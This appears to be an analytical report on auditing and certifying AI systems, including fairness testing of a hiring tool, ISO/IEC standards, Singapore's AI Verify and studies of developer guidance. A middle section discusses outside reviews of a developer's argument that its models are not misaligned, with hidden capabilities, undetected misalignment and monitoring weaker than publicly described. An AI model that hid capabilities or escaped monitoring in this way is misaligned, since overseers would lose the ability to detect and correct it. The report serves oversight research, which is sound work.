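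All seven of their methods for human oversight are controls. Five of the seven for robustness are tests, including stress testing and red teaming, but the wording of some doesn't clearly require the assessor to run a test. For red teaming, the assessor should "examine whether adversarial testing is conducted", which could be done by reading a report, without attacking the system. Anyone who commissions a test should therefore specify whether the assessor will run it or only confirm that someone else did.

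A tester first records exactly what is being tested. For the screening tool, that means the model version, the model's instructions, the score needed for selection and the type of job. A result for version 3.1 on applications for warehouse jobs may not hold for version 3.2 or for nursing jobs. If the tool relies on another company's language model, that company could change the model even if the tool's maker leaves its own code unchanged.

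**Data and metrics.** The tester then chooses applications that resemble those the tool will receive and that the maker has not used to train it. The metrics, thresholds and minimum sample for each group should already be fixed. The test also has to be hard enough to answer the question. If a safety threshold is "the model cannot do this", a high score on an easy test is of little help. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. It could not establish one from the tests alone and concluded that it would need more hard tasks.

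**Access.** A tester who can only submit applications and see the decisions can calculate selection rates, or change a name and see whether the decision changes. To find out why the tool rejects applicants with career breaks, the tester may need the model's inputs, its training data or its written reasoning. The developer often decides what access a tester gets. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it access to the model and its visible reasoning for 10 business days. METR ran only a few tests of its own, and much of its evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was not paid for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

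**Repeated runs.** A language model can give different answers to the same application. Suppose the maker runs its tool five times on the same 1,000 applications. The tool selects 300 people from group A each time, and 150, 153, 156, 158 and 163 of the 400 in group B. The average impact ratio is 0.78, but the maker could pass a threshold of 0.80 by reporting only the last run, which has a ratio of about 0.82. The test plan should therefore fix the number of runs and how to combine them. Repeated runs measure how much the tool's results vary for the same applicants, not how it would treat other applicants, so five runs on 1,000 applicants are not equivalent to a test on 5,000.

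A tool can also pass by chance, depending on which applicants are sampled. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 50% for group A and 37.5% for group B, a ratio of 0.75. A test on a random sample of 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B has about a 20% chance of measuring a ratio of 0.80 or more, which would be a pass. With ten times as many applicants, the chance falls below 1%. Reports should therefore give the sample sizes, the confidence interval and the rule for reaching the verdict, as well as the verdict itself.

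**Retesting.** Suppose a version of the tool selects 300 of 600 applicants in group A and 160 of 400 in group B, and passes with a ratio of exactly 0.80. The maker then updates the language model. On the same applications, the new version makes the same decisions for group A, but in group B it rejects 26 people the old version selected and selects 6 the old version rejected. It now selects 140 people from group B, which lowers the ratio to 0.70.

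Reusing the applications makes the change much easier to detect. If the update had no systematic effect on group B, the 32 changed decisions should split about evenly between selections and rejections, and a split as uneven as 26 to 6 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. If the tester had instead compared 160 selections in one sample of 400 with 140 in another, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about once in seven tests. However, a maker can tune its tool to a familiar test set, so the tester also needs new applications or some that the maker never sees.

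An update can fail the fairness test even if it makes the tool more accurate. If 16 of the 26 newly rejected people and 3 of the 6 newly selected people were unqualified, the tool would make six more correct decisions, and a maker that monitored only accuracy would record an improvement. AIQI reports that no widely adopted standard fully covers consistent performance after retraining, so the maker would have to decide which changes require a new test.

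### Product certificates and laboratories

ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Such a body evaluates the product against stated requirements, and someone not involved in the evaluation decides whether to certify it. A certification *scheme* specifies those requirements, the tests and any later surveillance. One scheme might require a test of a single sample of a fire extinguisher, while another might also require regular tests of extinguishers from the factory and audits of the manufacturer's quality management.

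The standard can apply to AI, but it has no criteria for a good hiring tool. Someone would have to write a scheme that specified, for example, a maximum false negative rate for each group and which updates invalidate the tool's certificate. According to ISO/IEC, a product scheme can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to avoid duplicate work. Relying on that certificate makes sense for records and staff training, but it can't replace measurements of the tool.

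Some AI products can already be certified. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, for instance, has criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy, and notified bodies can certify certain biometric systems under the EU AI Act. The value of a certificate depends on the criteria and on how much the assessor tests.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratory competence, requires a laboratory to use suitable methods, check that they work, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and keep enough records for someone to repeat the test. A laboratory that reports whether a product passes or fails must also document its *decision rule*, which specifies how it accounts for uncertainty. For the screening tool, the rule would determine whether a ratio of 0.80 with an interval of 0.69 to 0.92 is a pass.

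Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 covers particular tests, so a laboratory accredited to test software security may not be competent to test fairness. Under the standard, laboratories should also compare results with one another where possible. For AI, they could do this by testing the same frozen version of a model. If their results differed by more than their stated uncertainties, at least one laboratory would have missed a source of error. The standard's general rules suit AI well, but AI has few settled test methods for laboratories to apply.

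### Singapore's AI Verify

AI Verify checks both a company's processes and its AI models. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched it in 2022 and released it as open-source software through a new foundation in 2023. For each of its 11 principles, a company answers questions about its processes and lists documents as evidence. For fairness, explainability and robustness, the software also runs technical tests on the model. The original version worked with conventional models that classify or predict from tables and images, and the foundation later released a separate tool for language models.

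The screening tool's maker could use AI Verify to produce a report showing the tool's selection or error rates alongside the company's answers about oversight and accountability. The report would be harder than a management certificate to pass off as evidence of good performance, because readers would see the numbers. But the company can run the whole assessment itself, and AI Verify does not set ethical standards or guarantee that a system is free of bias. If the maker chose that metric, a ratio of 0.70 would appear in the report but would not make the tool fail.

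In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The tests covered complete applications in their actual context, not only the underlying models. According to the foundation's report, participants had to put considerable effort into deciding which risks mattered for each application. Ready-made test data was seldom suitable, so people and AI had to create realistic and difficult cases. Testing only the final output was sometimes not enough, so testers also examined intermediate steps, such as which documents a system retrieved before answering.

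The pilot also found that testing at scale often required language models to judge outputs, and that people had to check those judgements. Suppose a judge model misses 30% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. If 20% of the summaries are faulty, it will flag 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.02, or 15.6%, of all summaries. Testers can correct this figure only after people have labelled a sample of the summaries. The pilot produced useful practical advice, but it did not compare the tested applications with similar untested ones, so it cannot show how much testing improved the applications.

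### Outside review of a developer's argument

Neither a management audit nor a single test can settle whether the most capable models pose an acceptable risk of catastrophe, so some developers write an argument that combines many kinds of evidence, which an outsider then reviews. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an argument about *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

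The strength of such an argument depends on how its claims combine. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of unnoticed misalignment that would lead to an attempt at serious harm is 2%, and that safeguards would stop 60% of such attempts. The chance of harm by this route is then 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.8%. A reviewer who put the first figure at 10% would arrive at 4% with the same safeguards. Reviewers therefore have to examine each claim as well as the conclusion.

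Anthropic raised its rating of the overall misalignment risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

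Agreement on those grounds is fragile because limited capabilities can make a model safe today, but the next model may not have the same limits. The argument therefore has to be made again with stronger evidence about alignment or safeguards. The reviewers had also seen examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, that suggested its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

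Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without testing the models. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. A reviewer who relies on a developer's account can find weak reasoning, but may miss a problem the developer has not noticed. The August report disclosed that Anthropic had previously overlooked an eleven-month gap in a classifier that formed part of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

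METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as negative. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own evaluations. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might have found that Anthropic had carried out and documented its risk assessment, whereas METR could object that the assessment did not support its conclusion.

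Greater access can change what reviewers find. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind them.

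## Whether management standards improved results in other industries

A certificate or an outside review is more useful to a buyer if the companies that obtain one go on to build better systems. No published study appears to have tested this for ISO/IEC 42001 by comparing the error rates, selection rates or robustness of systems from certified and uncertified companies. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, calls even the evidence on adoption "thin", because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

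*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, cites studies by Mazzinghy and colleagues in logistics and by Ranjbar and colleagues in clinical settings that found gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust after organisations adopted the standard. These benefits go to the organisation, so the maker of the screening tool could gain its customers' trust even if the tool's impact ratio stayed at 0.70.

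The closest evidence comes from older industries, where researchers have had time to track thousands of factories operating under ISO 9001, its environmental counterpart ISO 14001, and laws requiring companies to make plans.

### Rules on technology, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguished three kinds of rule by the stage of a company's work that each one targets.

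| Kind of rule | Stage | A possible rule for the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Technology-based | Acting | The model must not use gaps in employment |
| Performance-based | Output | The impact ratio must be at least 0.80 |
| Management-based | Planning | The maker must assess the risk of unfair rejection, choose measures against it and check that they work |

A technology-based rule works best when companies operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly, because the regulator can then find one solution that suits them all. A performance-based rule requires a regulator that can measure the result, or something closely correlated with it, at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argued that the case for management-based rules is strongest when companies differ and results are hard to measure.

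Food safety is one example. American meat inspectors traditionally relied on sight and smell, which rarely detect microbes, and processing methods were changing quickly. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each processor to identify the hazards in its own plant, find the points where it could control them, set a limit at each point, monitor it and correct any failure. The processor chooses the limits, but the department can review its records and sample the meat.

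Companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks, and managers may be more willing to follow rules they wrote themselves. Requiring companies to plan can also make them look for problems they would not otherwise have thought worth the cost of finding, and fixing those problems sometimes saves money. But Coglianese and Lazer described these benefits as only potential, because a company may write a plan that suits its own interests, or write a good plan and ignore it.

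### How well AI fits the theory

The condition that companies differ clearly holds in AI. A hiring tool has little in common with a medical scanner, and developers replace their methods so often that a rule prescribing one would soon be out of date.

Results are harder to measure for some properties than for others. An authority that had the tool's decisions and each applicant's group could calculate the impact ratio in minutes. The false negative rate is much harder to calculate, because rejected applicants never get to do the job. Under the theory, a performance-based rule therefore suits selection rates, and a management-based rule suits harms that are difficult to count. Zhu and colleagues gave similar advice for AI principles.

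Coglianese and Lazer took the goal of a regulation as given and assumed that the government understood it at least in general terms, so their theory does not address disagreement about the goal itself. Hardly anyone disputes that a factory should release less poison, but people disagree about which definition of fairness a hiring tool should meet. If a rule on management leaves that choice to the maker, the maker chooses the goal as well as the means. Companies know their own products better than regulators do, which is a good reason to let them choose the means but not the goal.

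### Selection bias

Researchers cannot measure the effect of certification simply by comparing certified companies with uncertified ones, because better companies may be more likely to seek certification. Suppose 100 factories are well managed and 100 are badly managed. The well-managed ones cut their emissions by 10% and the others by 2%, with or without a certificate. If 80 of the well-managed factories and 20 of the badly managed ones become certified, the average cut is 8.4% among certified factories and 3.6% among the rest. Certification seems to have more than doubled the cut, although it had no effect.

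Comparing well-managed factories only with each other would remove the gap, but no public register records how well a factory is managed. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as a factory's past emissions, or find cases where someone other than the company decided whether it would adopt the standard.

Some state laws are of the second kind. Massachusetts, for example, requires companies that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to analyse how the chemicals move through their plants, make a plan to reduce them and have a state-authorised planner certify it. Companies do not have to carry out the plan, and the public cannot read it. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied pollution-prevention laws in 14 states, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants subject to management-based regulation reduced their toxic releases by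 more pounds than other plants did, and were more likely to cut pollution at its source.

This result is the most relevant to process standards because the plants did not volunteer. However, the states chose to pass the laws, and a state concerned about pollution may also inspect plants more often or give them more help.

Another weakness is that the data come from plants' own reports to a public federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, which cover only chemicals that a plant uses or makes in more than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use of a chemical from 10,500 to 9,500 pounds has reduced it by only about 10%, but its reported releases can fall to zero.

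*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) avoided some of these problems. It followed nearly 6,500 plants that had to report every year from 1988 to 2003, and counted only chemicals whose reporting thresholds had not changed. It compared plants' releases as states introduced programmes at different times, and estimated that the programmes reduced a plant's average annual releases by 11–15%. But the programmes consisted of technical advice, seminars, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for not reporting, so this estimate does not isolate the effect of compulsory planning.

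They found that plants responded to fees and penalties by changing their releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which weakens the case for replacing measurement with procedures. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for rules on management is strongest where results are hard to measure, but a study like Bennear's requires measured results. The statistical evidence therefore comes mostly from conditions where such rules are least necessary.

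### Voluntary certificates

Companies choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification. In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) examined more than 3,000 American facilities that the Clean Air Act regulates as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others, even after Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance with the law, and tried to correct for the decision to seek certification. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) estimated that certification also improved compliance with the law.

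These controls deal with the most obvious form of selection bias. They work less well if something changes just before certification, because the facility's history would not reflect it. For example, a new plant manager might want both a certificate and cleaner production. The facilities also faced legal limits on their pollution, so the studies cannot show what ISO 14001 achieves without such limits.

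*Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) describes other researchers as less optimistic, including King, Lenox and Terlaak; Dahlström and colleagues; and Ziegler and Rennings. It also notes that most facilities with an environmental management system, or parts of one, have no outside certification. Comparing certified and uncertified facilities may therefore understate the effect of a management system, because many uncertified facilities have one too.

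*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

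Matching can balance only characteristics recorded in the data. A company that expects to grow may obtain a certificate because its future customers demand one, and then grow as expected. Sales are also a poor measure of quality, since a certificate can bring in customers without any change in the product. Despite its size, the study had no measure of defects, which a quality management system is supposed to reduce.

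Certified companies also differ in how seriously they follow a standard. Christmann and Taylor (2006), in *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, surveyed companies in China with ISO 9000 certificates. Some had made the required practices part of their daily work, while others' adoption was largely symbolic. Companies tended to follow the standard more closely when customers cared about compliance, monitored it and were likely to punish failures. An average effect across certified companies can therefore combine real improvements in some with almost none in others.

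### Implants from an audited factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold silicone breast implants around the world. To save money, it filled some with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* describes how PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its business records and falsified invoices. French authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants. The implants ruptured unusually often, and several health agencies advised women to have them removed.

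Throughout this period PIP had a certified quality system. The German company TÜV Rheinland was its notified body, the same role the EU AI Act gives to outside assessors of some AI systems. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited the manufacturer eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV never inspected the business records or ordered an examination of the implants.

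A product test could have been quite effective. PIP mixed the two kinds of implant at random. If half contained industrial gel, a laboratory that tested five implants picked at random from hospital stocks would have had only a 3% chance of finding none with that gel. If one in ten contained it, the chance would have been 59%, and the laboratory would have needed a larger sample.

PIP was bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had checked the delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body.

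The Court of Justice ruled that the medical devices directive imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to act "with all due diligence". If there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations, and they had the power to make all of these checks. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but it left the conditions for compensation to national law (press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15*, 2017).

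The ruling requires an assessor to act on evidence of a problem, but an assessor that never examines the records or tests a product is unlikely to find such evidence.

### The French rulings

French courts disagreed for a decade about what TÜV should have noticed. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021), but an appeal court reversed the decision. The reversal would have forced about 1,700 women to repay compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Top French court nixes ruling on faulty breast implants* (2018). In October 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the reversal and sent the case to Paris.

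In a separate case in February 2021, the Cour d'appel (2021) became the first French appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It found an obvious mismatch, over several years, between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made. The court held that TÜV should have noticed this and investigated further, especially through unannounced visits, which would have exposed how PIP hid its own gel during the annual audits. The finding that the mismatch was obvious is hard to reconcile with the view that PIP's forged invoices made its purchases of medical gel look normal, because good enough forgeries would have hidden the mismatch from anyone reading the records.

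The Paris court also held TÜV partly liable that May, though it rejected many of the claims. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP* reported that TÜV's lawyer objected that the decision contradicted the *Schmitt* ruling and a judgment from Versailles that January.

The Cour de cassation decided four of the cases on 25 May 2023. It confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, but it overturned parts of the judgments. In one case, described in the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), it found the appeal court's reasoning contradictory. The appeal court had blamed TÜV's failings for certification marks from April 2001 onwards, but had dated the fraud to late 2002 and decided that auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004.

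### What carries over to AI

The French courts' reasoning suggests that AI auditors could do a simple check by comparing two sets of records that should agree. If the maker of the screening tool released 26 versions last year but has 19 test reports, it may have released seven versions without testing them. An auditor could find this discrepancy without knowing anything about machine learning. An auditor who suspected false records could test the version customers are using, on applications the maker has never seen and without warning the maker.

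PIP had to commit fraud to pass its audits because it used a gel other than the approved one. If the maker of the screening tool may choose its own threshold, it can pass an audit without deceiving anyone. Stricter auditing would have helped PIP's patients, but it would do little for job applicants unless somebody also set a limit for the tool.

Updates to AI systems also limit the comparison with other industries. They strengthen the case for regulating management, because a company with good procedures can test each new version. But they also make occasional audits less effective. If a company releases a new version every two weeks, it will release 26 between annual audits.

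Bennear's result offers some support for compulsory impact assessments, since planning seems to have helped even at companies that hadn't volunteered to do it. However, the potential savings at those factories may have mattered a great deal. A plant that uses less of a toxic chemical also buys less of it, so planning can reveal ways to save money. A fairer hiring tool might find an employer some good candidates it would have missed, but an employer with 1,000 applicants for ten vacancies may not care.

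Every plant also had to publish its releases in pounds each year, whether or not its state required a plan. The study therefore estimates the added effect of planning when the public can already see the results. Hiring tools have no such register, so researchers could repeat the study for them only if makers published selection and error rates calculated in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require makers to do this.

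## Whether guidance and tools change what developers do

Experiments on developers can avoid the selection bias that affects studies of certified factories. Researchers randomly assign developers a checklist, a code of ethics or a fairness tool, so the groups should otherwise differ only by chance. However, most of these experiments involve only a few dozen people and tasks that take an hour or two.

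The studies also measure different things. Suppose the maker of the screening tool gives its engineers an impact assessment template. The engineers might notice that the tool could reject people with career breaks and decide to remove employment gaps from the model's inputs. The new version might then reject fewer qualified applicants. But engineers who notice a problem may not decide to fix it, and the fix may not work. For example, the model might still infer the gaps from employment dates. An experiment that counts the problems engineers list measures only what they notice.

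### Noticing possible harms

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, asked 29 practitioners to fill in two fairness sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template for their own AI projects. They advertised the study as one about evaluating models, to attract people with no special interest in responsible AI (RAI). Everyone completed one section without help. For the other, they read short stories that a language model had written about harm their own system might cause.

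One randomly chosen group read ordinary stories, and the other read "sticky" stories, designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one sticky story, a maintenance system keeps postponing repairs to a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, until the lift traps him for hours.

| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the section without stories | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
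| Time on the section with stories | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed without stories | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed with stories | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm listed with stories | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The two kinds of story were about the same length, so reading time alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The software picks stories by how severe the harm is rather than how likely it is, so it could draw a team's attention away from common problems. Everyone used the template, so the experiment cannot show whether a template is better than none.

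Companies often assess the impacts of AI in teams. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants to find out whether AI helps such teams. Some teams discussed a chatbot companion, and others discussed a system that allocates donated kidneys. Half of the teams could ask an AI tool for hints, have it group their ideas, or look up real incidents.

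For the chatbot, teams with AI produced 242 benefits, risks and mitigations, 48% more than the 163 from teams without it. Raters recruited online also found the risks from teams with AI slightly more plausible, at 3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale. For kidney allocation, teams with AI produced 138 items and teams without it produced 98, but most quality ratings barely differed. (These counts, from the paper's table, imply a 41% increase, but its text gives 22%.) Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI.

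These results are less certain than the number of ideas suggests. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of task, brainstorming method and AI use, with one team for each, so a single talkative team could account for much of any difference between combinations. Govers and colleagues, two of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, were also testing a tool they had built.

*Farsight* (2024) examined whether the benefit of a tool lasts after people stop using it. The tool shows developers news reports of AI incidents and suggests possible uses of their application, the people affected and the harms that could result. Working on their own, 42 Google employees first listed possible harms from an email summariser. They then practised on another application with the full tool, a simpler version or a written guide. Finally, they listed possible harms from an article summariser, again on their own.

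People who had used the full tool listed on average 2.42 more harms than before, and those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) for the two versions of the tool were 1.21 and 1.27, so the average gain was more than one standard deviation, which is very large.

But the average likelihood and severity of the listed harms did not change significantly. The raters also barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four of the seven raters had co-written the paper, although they did not know which tool each participant had used. The experiment is good evidence that the tool produces longer lists, but a team with time to fix only two problems mostly needs to know which harms are most important.

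Someone other than the developer can spot harms. In *AI LEGO* (2025), a technical developer drafted a plan, and a product manager and a designer each looked for harms in it, using either a purpose-built tool or Google Docs. The plans were for fictional projects based on real incidents, so this experiment also studied whether people notice harms.

Documentation can reveal problems that are hard to see in the data. A *datasheet* is a structured description of why and how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while planning a face recognition system to identify repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior" for a chain of jewellery shops. Boyd had deliberately selected sample photographs of which 89% appeared to show white people and 71% showed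 men.

In Boyd's experiment, engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when participants may have been unusually alert to issues of race and policing. This would have affected both groups, but the datasheet's effect might be larger or smaller at another time. Boyd filled in the datasheet herself, using a well-documented collection of photographs, and a busy company might produce a much less detailed one.

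### Deciding differently

General principles seem to have little effect on decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at a fictional company. About half saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma.

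In one dilemma, developers could copy company data to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late whether they had seen the code (41 of 49) or not (47 of 56). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −14 to +14 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed an effect of five or ten points, but a large effect on this question is unlikely. Participants also only said what they would do, and they might act differently under pressure from a manager.

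Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had been willing to write such software, but some of the others had. This fits the idea that particular cases influence people more than general principles do. But McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways.

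Two months later, Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of their participants to look for changes in actual projects. Nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes, such as recruiting more varied people for data collection or checking labels more strictly. None of the three who had read ordinary stories described a concrete change.

Those six people are 67% of those who replied but only 24% of those contacted. The true share of those contacted who made changes could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 16 who did not reply made any, to 88%, if all of them did. That range assumes every reply was accurate, and nobody inspected the projects. People who had changed something may also have been more willing to reply.

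### Building a fairer model

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested the models that developers built. About 400 machine learning engineers, most of them at a university bootcamp and the rest freelancers, each built an algorithm to predict people's maths performance from the kind of information in a job application. They then applied it to 20,000 people whose test results the researchers already knew, whereas real hiring data include no such results for rejected applicants. The researchers also changed only the gender in some records to see whether the prediction changed.

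The experiment had four randomly assigned groups. Its registry entry, also called *Biased Programmers?*, describes the skewed data as a sample of people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths.

| Training data | Guidance | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions, and engineers worked longer |
| Skewed | None | The control group |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mainly not through less bias |
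| Skewed | The reminder and a short, plain paper on correcting skewed samples | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most did not follow it and built worse algorithms than those who got only the reminder |

A formula helps explain the result for the reminder. A model's mean squared error is the square of its bias, or average error, plus its variance, which measures how much its predictions scatter. Suppose women who score 270 receive predictions that average 260, with a standard deviation of 20. The mean squared error is 10² + 20² = 500. If a reminder makes engineers more careful and the standard deviation falls to 15, the error drops to 10² + 15² = 325, but the predictions still underestimate these women's scores by 10 points on average.

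Engineers who understood the technical paper did better, but they may have been better engineers to begin with. A fairer comparison, between everyone who received the paper and everyone who received only the reminder, gave mixed results. An organisation can't assume that its staff will follow guidance just because it is correct.

Biased training data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting in more effort and responding more strongly to incentives. This is a reason to prefer requirements on data, such as Article 10 of the EU AI Act, over a short awareness course. However, the researchers could give the engineers a representative sample, which the maker of a screening tool may not have.

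Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But two men's models tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions. A varied team may therefore help even if none of its members is less biased than average.

*Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment that also measured finished models. The researchers asked 12 data scientists to build one model to predict credit risk and another to predict income. They compared working without guidance, reading a short story about unfairness, and using Aequitas, a free toolkit that measures differences between groups. Both the story and the toolkit led to more responsible working practices and fairer models. Aequitas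 improved the fairness measures more but took more mental effort, while the story was better at increasing motivation.

The models' accuracy did not fall, but 12 people building two models each is too few to rule out a modest loss. Dong and colleagues believed theirs was the first controlled experiment of this kind, although Cowgill and colleagues had reported their much larger trial six years earlier. In both experiments, fairness improved most when engineers had either representative data or direct measurements of the gap between groups.

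Guidance might also work better if it appeared when an engineer was making the relevant choice. In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) describe a tool they built for this purpose. It traces how data move through an engineer's code and sends alerts about protected characteristics, variables that stand in for them, missing data and differences in model performance between groups. An engineer on the screening tool could learn that postcode was standing in for ethnicity before building the rest of the model.

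### What companies say they have adopted

People who use a tool in an experiment because a researcher asks them to may ignore it at work. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing a technology organisation that wanted to strengthen its responsible AI procedures, and interviewed five of its staff. The organisation had templates, training and a governance team that coached developers. Even so, responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings the researchers attended. One data scientist skipped the template's sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, only to show clients that it had complied.

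This organisation could truthfully have said in a survey that it used impact assessments. A manager may know that a template exists without knowing when teams fill it in. Whoever runs or pays for a survey can also influence the answers, especially if they sell compliance services or employ the respondents. The researchers had unusual access because the organisation had invited them to help, but they could not record meetings and saw only one organisation.

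An outsider can check some claims about adoption more easily than others:

| What the maker of the screening tool might say | What an outsider with access could check | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "We assess impacts before development" | Whether the assessment is older than the first code | Whether it influenced the design |
| "We train our engineers in fairness" | Attendance records and test scores | Whether the engineers use what they learned |
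| "We test every version for bias" | Test reports for each version, and the result of repeating a test | Whether the chosen measure reflects what matters to applicants |

Interviews can help explain why developers may not use the tools they have. Holstein and colleagues, cited by Dong and colleagues, interviewed 35 practitioners and found that companies gave staff little incentive to use fairness tools, particularly when performance reviews ignored the results. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of tools for documenting datasets, found that designers tended to put off integrating their tools into everyday work. It recommends solutions for institutions rather than for individual developers. An institution could, for example, set aside time for writing datasheets and refuse to approve a model without one.

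### Do checklists breed box-ticking?

Critics worry that checklists replace thought with paperwork. The templates filled in after the work support this concern, as do results from the experiment that followed. Six of its 29 participants left the space for harms blank when they first worked on Microsoft's template without stories. Some of those who later saw ordinary stories only skimmed them, and one asked, "So can I just copy and paste it." AI assistance can have a similar effect. A participant in Govers and colleagues' workshops said people became less critical of the tool's suggestions under time pressure.

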